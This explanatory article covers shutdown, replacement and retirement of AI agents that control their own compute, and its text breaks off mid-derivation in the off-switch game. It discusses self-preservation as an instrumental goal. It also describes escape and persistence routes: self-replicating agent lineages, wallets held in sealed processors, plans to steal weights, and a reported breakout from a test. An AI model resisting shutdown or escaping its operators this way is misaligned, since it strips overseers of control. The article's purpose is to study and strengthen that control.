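# Shutdown, replacement and retirement procedures for AI systems that control their own compute

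## AI systems that control their own compute

Some AI systems can buy, allocate or administer the computing resources on which they run. A company may put one in charge of its servers, or a hobbyist may give one a cryptocurrency wallet and let it pay its own hosting bills. Shutting down such a system can take more than switching off one machine, and people disagree about who should be able to do it and under what conditions. Removal is the general term for ending a system's service, whether the operator stops it, transfers its work to another system or retires it permanently.

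### Models, instances and operators

A model is roughly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are produced by training and determine the model's output for any given input. The file does nothing until someone loads it onto processors and starts a program that feeds it text or images. Each running copy is called an instance, and has its own memory of what it has been doing, its own tools (such as a web browser or a command line) and its own credentials (the passwords and keys that let it into accounts). An instance is called an agent when software lets it take many steps toward a goal, instead of answering one question and waiting. All of this requires compute, meaning processors, storage, network access and power. The operator is the person or organisation with the authority to run the system and to stop it.

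When an operator stops an agent on a rented server, only that instance ends. The weights remain on that disk and any other disk they were copied to, and anyone who has them and enough compute can start a new instance. If a backup also holds the agent's memory and credentials, the new instance can continue from roughly where the old one stopped. Other instances may still be running. Work the agent started elsewhere, such as a recurring payment or a job on a second server, does not automatically stop when the instance does.

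The developers of most commercial models keep the weights, and many customers run instances through the developer's service. When a customer stops an agent, this does not affect the model, which the customer has no authority to shut down. The customer wants to end one particular combination of memory, credentials, money and work in progress. People who talk about shutting "the system" down usually mean that combination more than the weights.

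### Delegated, owned and taken compute

An agent controls its compute when it can in practice obtain, allocate or keep the resources it runs on. It can gain this control in different ways, and how it does so determines what an operator can take back.

Control is delegated when a human sponsor gives an AI system control of compute but keeps the account. For example, an agent might administer a company's cluster (a group of linked computers), starting and stopping jobs within a monthly cloud budget, and some of those jobs may be its own. The company still pays the bill and can cancel the agent's credentials.

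Control is owned when the agent pays for compute from funds it holds itself, typically in a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) that whoever has the wallet's cryptographic key controls the money, without a bank having to verify their identity. "Owned" describes only the practical situation, because legal systems do not currently recognise AI software as an independent legal actor. In law, the money belongs to someone else or to no one.

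An AI agent takes control of compute without permission when it runs on machines whose owners never agreed to it, or spends more than its sponsor allowed. The closest familiar example is a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The owner of the hardware may not know there is an agent to shut down.

People who write about agents and money often fail to distinguish delegated control from owned control. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents that handle payments, requires an "autonomous financial agent" to plan and carry out transactions without human approval of each one. Its definition of "wallet" includes crypto wallets, accounts held by a custodian, and payment credentials lent by a user. That breadth is sensible for studying theft and fraud, but it hides the distinction that matters most for removing an agent, because nobody can cancel a private key the way a custodian can freeze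 an account or a user can cancel a card.

### Self-sovereign agents

At the far end of owned control stands what Qu and colleagues, writing in April 2026, call a self-sovereign agent. They define it as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces "without requiring ongoing human participation in its operational lifecycle". Four properties make this more precise:

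- Operational independence: the system performs tasks without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it acquires, manages and spends enough money, compute credits or paid services to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can migrate, copy or restart itself across different infrastructures, so that no single actor can easily shut it down alone.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when its environment changes.

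Many ordinary agents already have the first property. The third makes difficulty of shutdown part of the definition, so no single party can reliably shut down a fully self-sovereign agent.

Qu and colleagues also restrict the analysis to agents that keep the high-level objective their developer gave them, and they assume that the underlying models keep following instructions. The problem they describe therefore comes from where the agent runs and who pays for it, even if the agent never turns against its makers. A goal-directed system might also avoid shutdown because it cannot finish its task once stopped, but that is a separate concern.

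Qu and colleagues divide self-sovereignty into four levels. At level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts, the compute and the means of payment. A human can switch everything off by ending the process or revoking the credentials, and they call termination at this level trivial. This holds as long as the sponsor's own access does not run through the agent, which might not be the case if the agent controls a whole cluster.

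A level 2 agent holds funds, buys its own services and earns enough to cover them, so its sponsor can no longer stop it by refusing to pay. But it still runs on a particular host, or through an account that requires proof of the holder's identity, and the host's operator can shut it down regardless of how much money it has.

At level 3 the agent can rent new machines, copy its keys, memory and policies onto them, and resume work there without help. People can still stop any instance they find, but the agent is now a lineage of instances that dies out only if people stop them faster than it creates new ones. The developer may still be able to stop the lineage by cutting off its money. Qu and colleagues sketch three arrangements: every copy keeps its own independent wallet, all copies share one wallet with the developer, or each copy keeps a private wallet and, once the balance passes a threshold,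 pays a fraction of the surplus into a second wallet that it shares with the developer. Only the second arrangement lets the developer stop the lineage by withdrawing its funds. Qu and colleagues expect the second and third to appear first because they pay the developer, so some early level 3 agents would probably have a financial off switch.

An agent at level 4 also rewrites its own strategies, tools and code, tests the changes and deploys them, and no single organisation directs it any longer. Humans can mostly shut off only what the agent depends on, such as servers and money. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental, adding friction for fully automated customers, and checking in sensitive settings whether a customer is human. They also want authorities to be able to freeze or seize the agent's funds, although they note that nobody can disable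 a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level. Presumably authorities would have to freeze the funds through the exchanges and shops where the agent spends them.

They consider the objection that cloud companies, platforms and governments will prevent AI agents from controlling their own compute, and answer that central control affects how common such agents are but cannot rule them out. That seems right, but central control can still help with removing a particular agent, because every host that refuses to serve it makes removal easier.

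### The break-even condition

Everything above level 1 depends on the agent earning its keep. Qu and colleagues write the condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is expected revenue over some period and the right-hand side is operating cost over the same period: running the model (inference), outside tools and services, server rental and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. They concede that the evidence for agents meeting this condition is thin. Agents lose the thread over long jobs as small early errors pile up, attempts at self-modification often break things that used to work, and no benchmark measures revenue and cost together. Their main number is a success rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built from 240 real freelance projects. Human evaluators judge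 whether a paying client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to a professional's.

That 2.5% figure dates from the benchmark's launch in 2025. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety, in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reported 15.8% for Anthropic's model Fable 5. The projects paid their human freelancers a mean of $632.60 and a median of $200, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. These figures allow a rough calculation in dollars a day.

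Suppose an agent uses Fable 5 to attempt one such project a day and collects the full human price only if the client accepts the work. Its expected revenue is 0.158 × $632.60, or about $100 a day. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If the agent spends all of that, it loses about $50 a day and would need a success rate of about 24% to break even. If it spends less than $100 a day on average, it already makes a profit. The same calculation for other agents on the benchmark gives the following results.

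| Agent | Success rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, at the 2025 launch | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

Opus 4.8 therefore clears the bar by $3, but this result is unreliable because a few large projects raise the average price considerably. If Fable 5 succeeded only on $200 jobs, it would bring in about $32 a day. However, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that took humans longer, so agents may be able to complete the large jobs too. The spending limits seem to reflect the price of running the model, in which case renting a graphics processor would be an extra expense. Clients would also surely pay a machine less than a person once machines were bidding.

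A bigger difference between the benchmark and earning a living is that agents on the benchmark are given their work and don't have to find customers. Scale AI also left out projects that need direct contact with a client. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue more generally that the tasks in such tests are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply that an AI can do a whole job.

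A possible example is *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*, a blog post by samiopenlife that is presented as an AI agent's own accounts. On a budget of about $30 a day, the agent spent $2,370 over 79 days and earned $50. Two publishing platforms closed its accounts, a job market for agents rejected all its bids, and another market produced no jobs. No one has verified the story, but it describes failures to get hired and to keep an account open, which the Remote Labor Index does not test.

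Qu and colleagues reply to this kind of pessimism that an agent need not be profitable at everything or all the time, and that a narrow niche is enough. They cite a 2025 LinkedIn post whose author claimed that an agent had written and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or some $29 a day. They also cite a model, MiniMax M2.5, whose maker reports running costs of around a dollar an hour, or $24 a day if it runs continuously. Together, the two figures imply a surplus, but the earnings cover only one week and both claims are unchecked. The figures do at least show how little an agent with modest needs would have to earn to cover its costs.

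### Truth Terminal and other real cases

The best-known agent with its own money is Truth Terminal, which Qu and colleagues count as a partial form of self-sovereign agent. The researcher Andy Ayrey built it on Llama 70b, an openly available model, and gave it limited autonomy to post on the social network X, according to *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* from the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. In October 2024 its posts inspired a cryptocurrency token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, and some people consider Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire because of the token's rise. The investor Marc Andreessen had also sent it a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. In its account of that grant, IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* describes the agent as semi-autonomous, with Ayrey in the role of approver.

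On this evidence, Truth Terminal belongs below level 2. A gift and a lucky token are not the steady revenue that the break-even condition requires, and an agent with a human approver is not operationally independent. The agent also did not keep a fortune it could spend. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that it had $17,485 in assets under management on 30 November 2025. In the paper's latest figures, the agent's treasury had lost money overall, while token holders were still ahead by a combined $24.1 million.

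In a study of crypto investment agents, Yu and colleagues picked ten of about 1,900 AI-branded projects to examine closely and found that only three actively traded with pooled funds. Developers at one of the two main agent frameworks told them that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. Even where every transaction was public, Yu and colleagues could not establish whether software had started it or a person had signed it by hand. Two of the three researchers work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, which gives them little reason to disparage the field, so the finding deserves some weight. It also means that an outsider who wants such an agent stopped may be unable to tell whether there is an operator to ask.

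*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) argues against the idea that a wallet makes an AI agent independent. It distinguishes intelligence autonomy, which an agent has if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of fixed rules, from execution autonomy, which it has if nobody can tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. Modern agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but generally little execution autonomy, because an administrator can turn off the servers. A wallet lets an agent pay for things without asking each time, which it could also do through an ordinary payment service, but this is automation and provides neither kind of autonomy. Operators may still shut down the model or the machines it runs on.

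That is correct for a wallet alone, and it describes levels 1 and 2 well. It is less clear whether it holds for agents deliberately built to escape their operators, and Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers that need research. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper on agents that outlive their owners, describes what such an agent would need. Decentralised networks run models for a fee under contract, and a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor, lets the agent generate keys that nobody, including its deployer, can extract. Such an agent "does not die; it only goes bankrupt", and anyone can revive it for a small sum, so cutting off its income may only pause it.

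The paper's further claim that none of the parties involved can stop the agent seems too strong. A sealed processor hides what runs inside it, but the machine's owner can still turn it off. The deployer can no longer drain the wallet or sign in the agent's place, so stopping the agent depends on every willing host deciding not to run it.

### Pause, shutdown, replacement and retirement

Turning off an AI system can mean any of four procedures, which affect the parts of the system differently. A pause temporarily stops a system, which may later resume. A shutdown stops every running instance of a system and the work the system has started. Replacement transfers a system's tasks, resources and authority to another system, called the successor. Retirement is the planned, lasting end of a system's service.

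| | Instances | Weights | Credentials | Money | Unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop, with their memory intact | Stay in place | Go on hold | Stays put, though bills may continue | Waits |
| Shutdown | All stop | May stay in storage | Operator revokes them | Operator freezes or recovers it | Stops too, wherever it runs |
| Replacement | Stop once the successor has taken over | May stay in storage for a return | Successor receives its own; the old ones lapse | Passes to the successor | Passes to the successor |
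| Retirement | Stop for good | Operator archives or deletes them, as planned | End permanently | Goes to a recipient named beforehand | Operator completes or closes it first |

The table shows what each procedure is supposed to do. Most of this is routine under delegated control, because the sponsor holds the accounts, but owned control causes problems in nearly every column. If an agent that rents its own server is paused, the rent still falls due. If nobody pays, the host eventually deletes the machine and perhaps the only copy of the agent's memory, so the pause becomes a destructive shutdown that nobody decided on. If an agent that holds a crypto wallet is replaced, giving its successor the key is not enough, because any leftover copy of the old agent's files can still be used to spend the funds. Somebody has to move the funds to a new wallet, and if the key exists only inside the old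 agent, that agent has to do it.

The weights column also has limits. Truth Terminal runs on a modified version of Llama, a model that anyone can download. Retiring Truth Terminal could mean archiving Ayrey's modified weights, closing the account on X and settling what happens to the wallet, but it could not mean deleting Llama itself.

How much removal depends on the agent's cooperation varies with the agent's level. The sponsor of a level 1 agent can mostly do without cooperation. For a level 3 lineage with private wallets, an instruction the agent obeys might be by far the fastest way to stop every copy, but whoever gives it would want a fallback in case the agent did not obey. For any system that controls its own compute, when should removal happen, who decides, and how is the decision enforced if the system does not cooperate?

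## Keeping compute and the off switch in human hands

Human custody is the view that no AI system should hold compute that humans cannot withdraw, so that people can remove a system even if it does not cooperate. In the milder form, an agent may use as much compute as its operator allows, but people keep the accounts, machines and money behind it and can take them back without the agent's help. Supporters of a stricter form would not let AI systems control compute at all, at least once the systems are capable enough to be dangerous.

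### The case for custody

An operator who is unsure whether an agent is safe should keep custody unless the inconvenience is very large or the chance of a serious fault is tiny. If the agent would have been fine on its own, keeping custody causes some inconvenience, and the operator can loosen the arrangement later. But an operator who gives up custody of an agent that turns out to be faulty may have no way to regain custody.

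An operator who can cut off an agent's processors and network connection does not need to know why it is misbehaving before stepping in. The cause might be a bug, an attacker who has rewritten the agent's instructions, or the fact that the agent cannot finish its task once stopped. In every case the agent needs processors, and it usually needs a network connection to do much harm.

The equipment that cuts off an agent can be much simpler than the agent. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, calls this solve-verify asymmetry, meaning that checking a specific safety condition can be easier than solving the agent's task. A network rule can block the public internet without anyone understanding how the agent plans to do its job, and a small program can check whether a process is still running even if it can't do what the process does. Lu adds that this does not extend to every safety property.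 For example, it may be very hard to find out whether a long piece of code is harmless.

Finally, human custody seems to reduce an agent's performance very little. An agent with a revocable cloud account can rent a thousand servers as quickly as an agent with its own wallet. It loses only the ability to keep running after its operator wants it to stop. Some people want that ability, for instance to build an agent that outlives its owner or resists censorship, and custody would prevent them from having it. But it is hard to see what a company that wants its invoices processed would lose.

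### The strict form

All of this assumes that people will notice a problem while they can still withdraw the compute, and will then do it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt both. They are the authors of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of smarter-than-human AI, and they make the argument in a page of its online supplement, If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?*

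The most powerful models run in corporate data centres, and companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. Yudkowsky and Soares write that companies that observed AI systems planning to steal their own weights found a reason to dismiss each incident, either that the system was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. A smarter system would have an incentive to hide its plans until it could escape. By the time its operators noticed, it might already be running in a data centre in a rogue state, or as smaller copies on stolen computers.

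Some of those dismissals may have been correct, since a contrived test is weaker evidence. But an off switch that nobody is willing to use gives no protection, so the habit of dismissing warnings matters even if each dismissal is reasonable. By contrast, according to Gulf News, OpenAI says its most severe monitoring alerts should lead to a pause of the relevant activity unless responders establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

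Yudkowsky and Soares's argument only partly supports a rule against AI systems holding compute. If an AI system can run on stolen computers, refusing it an account makes little difference, so people would have to refuse earlier, when they decide whether to build it. Anthony Aguirre proposes this approach in *Keep the Future Human*. According to the summary in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), governments would prevent the development of smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose AI by limiting the compute anyone can use to create it. Features built into the chips would enforce the limit, and developers would face greater liability for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. Humans would then hold the compute before training starts, so they would not have to win it back from a finished system.

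Barring every AI system from controlling compute would go too far. For years, websites have used simple programs that rent extra servers when traffic rises and release them at night. Nobody worries about these programs, because they can do nothing else. The milder form seems sufficient for weak systems, but clearly not for a system that could break out of any account. The two camps mainly disagree about where current systems fall between these extremes, and whether anyone would notice a system becoming too capable for the milder form. In July 2026, OpenAI's research models, running with reduced safeguards, broke out of a test and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, so the milder form may stop being sufficient at a lower level of capability than its supporters would like.

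### Five layers of support

Different people supply the things an agent depends on, and each can withdraw support separately. The speeds below are rough and assume that somebody has already decided to act.

| Layer | Who can withdraw it | How fast it acts | What it may leave running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The operator, or any service that accepts them | Seconds to minutes, though an open session may last until it expires | Programs the agent already started, and any access it obtained separately |
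| Payment | Whoever holds the account or card | Days or weeks, depending on the host's patience | Everything, until the host acts |
| Network access | The operator, the host or the internet provider | Seconds | Programs on the machine itself, and work already sent elsewhere |
| Hosting machine | The machine's owner, or a customer through the host's control panel | Seconds to minutes | Other machines, and the files on disk |
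| Power | The data centre, the electricity supplier or the state | Seconds to hours, because of backup batteries and generators | Machines at other sites |

Revoking credentials is the least disruptive option, provided the agent has its own. If it runs under an employee's login, the operator cannot lock out the agent without locking out the employee, and may hesitate. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the digital security company DigiCert recommends listing all of an organisation's agents, dividing them into small groups and assigning each agent workload an identity. The operator can then revoke that identity through the cloud platform's existing controls. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular would add credentials that expire automatically.

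Stopping payment is too slow for an emergency. A prepaid server keeps running until the period ends, and a host may tolerate an overdue bill for weeks. If the agent pays from its own wallet, the operator does not control payment.

Cutting the network is fast and stops new effects on the outside world, but the machine keeps working. Turning off the machine solves that, though it may not keep the program off. Large clusters usually run under management software that maintains a set number of copies of a program and replaces any that stop. If an operator stops a copy without also setting that number to zero, the software will start another within a minute or so. Engineers install the software to do this, so the restart is not a sign of anything sinister.

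Cutting power is the bluntest option, because it also stops other customers' work. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward technically if the AI system is confined to data centres. If it has spread widely across personal computers, the last resorts they list for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and pervasive cyber weapons. They think it is unclear whether even these would work.

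They also grade how ready various controls are. They see no technological hurdles to data-centre controls, such as kill switches for a centre's chips. Controls built into the chips, and limits on consumer computers, get their lowest grade, which means that no working prototypes exist. These grades favour custody of large, known data centres, where most of the powerful chips are, and suggest that custody gets much harder once a capable model can run on a gaming computer.

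An operator can test whether it really controls an agent's compute by imagining that the agent has changed every password it can reach. The operator controls any layer it could still withdraw. If a company's cluster agent also administers the firewall, the cloud account and the staff logins, the company may find that only its hosting provider can cut the agent off.

### The NCSC's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, recommends much of this in interim advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice was published on 20 August 2026 and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency wrote that organisations should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" on an agent, and that this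 may take more than stopping the agent's own process. Operators should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and interrupt the link between the agent and the infrastructure that runs its model.

An agent is often a fairly small program that sends text to a model on somebody else's servers and carries out whatever comes back. If the operator cuts the connection to the model, the program cannot choose its next step. The model's supplier can also cut the agent off by refusing its key. Scripts that the agent has already launched will keep running, however, because they no longer need the model.

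Most of the advice concerns what an organisation should arrange beforehand so that pulling the plug works. Turner reports these recommendations:

- Decide how much autonomy the agent needs, and do not rely only on the safeguards built into the model.
- Run the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls which local and network resources it can reach, and deny connections by default where possible.
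- Give each agent its own identity, only the permissions it needs, and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. An intermediate server can insert credentials into the agent's requests so that the agent never sees them.
- Keep logs that nobody can alter, name the people responsible, and watch higher-risk agents in real time.
- Consider starting with experiments in office hours, and move to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

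The NCSC also grades network restrictions on a four-level scale, from unrestricted access up to no external network at all, with the model hosted locally. A similar scale for compute runs from an agent that shares a machine with other programs to one on dedicated hardware. At the top network level, no outside supplier can cut the agent off, so shutting it down depends on the operator's own switch. That is probably a good trade-off, because an agent with no external network can do little outside the building, but it does mean fewer people can stop it.

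The advice suits agents whose sponsor owns every layer, as is the case for nearly all agents in companies today. An operator cannot apply it to an agent that has moved to a server the operator does not rent.

### Fast switches and slow decisions

Each layer works only after somebody decides to use it. OpenAI's rule gives responders up to 30 minutes before a pause, and an agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take another 180 actions in 30 minutes. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx compared deploying an agent to taking on a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission. He said someone has to be able to stop it "immediately, without a meeting".

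Automatic equipment could react faster. The chip company NVIDIA launched a product called Sentry on 28 September 2026. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a processor that sits in a server and handles its network traffic separately from the main processors. NVIDIA claims that Sentry continuously monitors agents from outside both the agent and the server's own software, and can quarantine an agent "in milliseconds" after detecting a threat.

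These are a vendor's claims about its own product. The design addresses a real problem, because an agent with full administrative rights on a server could alter any safety software there but should not be able to reach software on a separate processor. The response time in milliseconds is less informative because it covers only threats that Sentry has already detected, and detection is the hard part when an agent uses permitted tools for a bad purpose. Automatic quarantine also makes false alarms more disruptive, since no person checks the alarm before the work stops.

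### Coordinated shutdown

Even a fast and correct decision to stop an agent can leave its work running. For example, a company might ask an agent to tidy up old files across its cluster. The agent starts forty jobs, passes ten folders to a second agent and schedules the whole procedure to repeat every Sunday. If someone then stops the first agent, the forty jobs and the second agent keep running, and the whole procedure starts again on Sunday.

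Lu proposes a procedure for this called coordinated shutdown. It is meant for environments in which developers test AI agents, but most of it would apply to a company's cluster too. In outline it works like this:

1. From the beginning, the environment keeps a record of all work that each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. The agents cannot edit the record.
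2. When a stopping condition occurs, a program called the shutdown controller uses the record to find all the related work.
3. The controller disables anything that would start because the agent stopped. If a service has to keep operating, a trusted replacement takes over.
4. The controller stops the agent, cancels running and pending tasks, and disables schedules. This includes work that other agents or programs started on the basis of the first agent's output, where necessary.
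5. The controller revokes access and disables any saved instructions or changed settings that could restart the work.
6. An independent verifier checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access.
7. People use the verifier's findings to decide what to investigate and whether to resume. Before a restart, they check the configuration and review any saved memory or files the system will reuse.

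Many systems have a standby program that takes over when it stops receiving a regular signal from the main program. This is a sensible way to keep a website online, but in a shutdown it means that stopping the agent starts new work unless the controller disables the standby program first.

The verifier is separate from the controller because a controller that works from a list can confirm only that it has dealt with everything on the list. If the agent started an unrecorded job, the controller will report success while the job is still running. A verifier that inspects the machines themselves might find it. Lu therefore wants the verifier's criteria and records protected from both the agents and the software that carries out the shutdown. A successful check still confirms only the conditions that the verifier checked.

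Complete records also limit the damage from the shutdown itself. If the records have gaps, the operator cannot tell which jobs belong to the agent and may have to stop unrelated work to be safe.

Coordinated shutdown cannot reverse what has already happened outside the operator's systems. Gulf News gives the example of an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is complete, is pending or can still be stopped. If the agent has changed customer records, halting it prevents further changes but does not correct those already made.

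This careful order conflicts somewhat with the NCSC's advice to halt activity immediately. Lu says that in an emergency the verifier should check what remains after the shutdown and not delay it. An operator could also cut the network at the outer boundary first, which stops most new external effects, and then go through the remaining steps inside. This would not help with a standby program outside the boundary, because losing the connection would start it, so operators need to know about such programs before the emergency.

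### What makes a system hard to unplug

Critics of the custody view can accept all of this and still object that real systems grow out of their operators' control. They may grow too fast for anyone to react, or so gradually that nobody sees a reason to. An off switch is a poor defence against this, but custody also lets operators set limits that work without anyone watching. For example, if the cloud account permits only twenty servers, the agent cannot use it to rent a twenty-first. The limit fails if the agent finds compute elsewhere, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares worry about.

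Engineers try to avoid single points of failure so that a service survives the loss of a machine, a building or a power line, but this redundancy also makes the service harder to turn off. An operator can spread a service across many machines and still keep authority over it in one place. If the service runs in five data centres under one account, whoever holds that account can close all five. Human custody is therefore compatible with reliable engineering, as long as the agent cannot open another site under an account of its own.

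Dependence is a harder problem to solve. When a hospital or a bank relies on a system, turning it off hurts people, and those people have a reason to oppose the shutdown even if the system is doing harm elsewhere. IT Brew points out that a shutdown could disrupt critical services, and that when AI is part of a company's software, it may be unclear whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer has the authority to shut it down. Custody guarantees that the operator can stop the system, but it doesn't reduce the harm to people who rely on it. To reduce that harm, the operator needs to build a fallback system before people become dependent on the original.

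Once a system can copy itself or hire services, it can expand beyond the operator's accounts. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal kill switch is "near impossible to implement today", and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He advises organisations to control their own agents and defend their systems against everyone else's. Like Qu and colleagues, Barnett and colleagues would try to slow the spread by checking customers, and would extend the checks from cloud companies to online financial services and freelance platforms. Such checks would probably stop some agents and raise costs for the rest, but they would not stop agents from running on stolen machines.

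### The off switch as a target

A switch that stops every instance of a widely used agent could also be used to cause an outage. An attacker who gained control of it could halt thousands of businesses at once, or extort money by threatening to. Making the switch more reliable also makes it more valuable to attackers.

Operators can reduce this risk by limiting how many agents each switch can stop. Under Trzupek's scheme of separate groups, somebody who steals the authority to stop one group gains no power over the others. It also helps if the authority to pause an agent doesn't include the authority to read its data, redirect its work or delete its memory, because a thief could then do little more than interrupt it. An operator might let any one of several staff members pause an agent but require two of them to agree before anyone deletes it. These measures don't remove the risk of outages,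 so the case for human custody depends on an outage usually being less harmful than an agent nobody can stop, though this may not be true in an intensive care unit.

The legitimate holder of an off switch can also abuse it. A government that can turn off AI systems anywhere could use that power against a newspaper or opposition party that relies on them. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the measures they describe would significantly expand international governmental authority over AI development. They reply that governments that wait until dangerous systems are in use would need much more invasive measures, which might fail anyway. Targeted oversight of chips and data centres now could therefore reduce intrusion later.

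That reply will persuade only people who already expect dangerous systems. It also addresses how much power the authorities would need, but not who would prevent them from misusing it. For a company's own agents, the risk of abuse by the state hardly arises, because the company already has the right to turn off its own servers. That risk is therefore a much stronger objection to a global shutdown capability than to ordinary custody.

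### The pressure to delegate

People may also lose custody gradually, without anyone deciding to give it up. A company that makes its agent wait for human approval before renting a server will be slower than a competitor that does not. An engineer who has to approve the same request fifty times a week will eventually let the agent approve it. After a few years of such decisions, the agent may administer most of the accounts the operator would need in order to shut it down.

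An operator can keep custody of an agent's compute without approving each action. It can let the agent rent servers freely within a budget while keeping control of the account, so the agent can still work quickly. Far fewer permissions endanger custody: changing the budget, creating new accounts, editing the logs and altering the firewall. An operator loses little by refusing these.

In May 2026, before the incidents of the summer, the NCSC urged organisations to consider whether a task needs AI at all, to start with small pilots, and to decide before deployment who approves an agent's access and who can stop it (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). A company that follows this advice at least has someone responsible for objecting when the agent's permissions grow.

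Legislators could also ease some of the competitive pressure by putting every firm under the same rule. IT Brew reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would require companies that build the most powerful AI to keep a working means of stopping it. Such a law could make the ability to stop AI a routine part of doing business, like fire exits. But the duty would fall on developers, who can control their own services but not copies of a model that other people run independently. The law would also do little about engineers who are tired of approving requests.

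## Designing systems that accept shutdown

Human custody gives little protection against an agent that has found compute elsewhere, or that has gradually taken over the accounts its operator would need to stop it. In both cases the operator partly relies on the agent to cooperate. An AI system is shutdownable if it stops when an authorised operator tells it to and does not try to influence whether the operator tells it. For more than a decade, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to design goals that would make a system behave this way even if its other goals are wrong.

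### Why most goals favour staying on

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-preservation is likely to be an instrumental goal for a robot, meaning a subgoal that helps it complete whatever task it has. A robot can therefore have this goal without anyone programming it in. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, explains that even a robot indifferent between life and death must avoid death if death would stop it from achieving its goal.

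The same reasoning applies to resources. More servers and money would help an agent with almost any task, so it has a reason to keep a server it has finished using in case it needs it later.

The argument makes several assumptions about the agent:

- It chooses actions for their effect on some future outcome. A chatbot that answers one message at a time may not.
- The outcome would be worse without it. If a second robot would fetch the coffee just as well, switching off the first costs nothing.
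- It can tell that somebody may switch it off, and it has some way to prevent this.
- It has no other goal that outweighs finishing the task.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the last assumption. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and staying on could help with one of them while harming the rest. Thorstad focuses on human extinction and similar catastrophes, where the assumption is hardest to defend because a catastrophe would ruin most of the goals an agent might have. But an agent that administers a company's cluster might delay a shutdown just to finish the month's invoices, which would hardly conflict with its other goals. The criticism therefore weakens the argument that agents will cause a catastrophe more than the argument that they will resist shutdown in ordinary ways.

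Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with theorems about how many goals favour staying on. Alexander Turner and colleagues argued in 2021 that optimal agents avoid shutdown under most reward functions (the rules that score outcomes). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a result about most reward functions reveals little about the one an agent actually has, and that feasible technical fixes would remove the threat.

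Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar partly anticipated the first objection in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which counts only reward functions that fit the agent's training. They imagine an agent in a situation unlike any it met in training, where it can switch off for good or move to states that it can revisit indefinitely. For any reward function under which switching off is best, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the revisitable states gives a new function that fits the training equally well. If the agent is patient enough, switching off is not best under the new function. So with nine revisitable states, at most one in ten of the functions that fit the training favours switching off.

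Counting reward functions can show what a trained agent will probably do only if training is equally likely to produce each function. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible. Someone who has learned not to steal does not need separate training to avoid stealing an unattended albino snake, and language models also apply what they have learned to new cases. That seems right for current models. Researchers therefore have to test whether a trained model will resist shutdown, because counting reward functions can't settle it.

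### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose removing a robot's reason to resist shutdown by making it unsure what people want. In their game, the robot tries to maximise value for a human but does not know exactly how valuable its next action would be. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Being off is worth 0.

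Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The expected value of acting alone is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

A human who never errs will allow the action only if it is good, so deferring is worth

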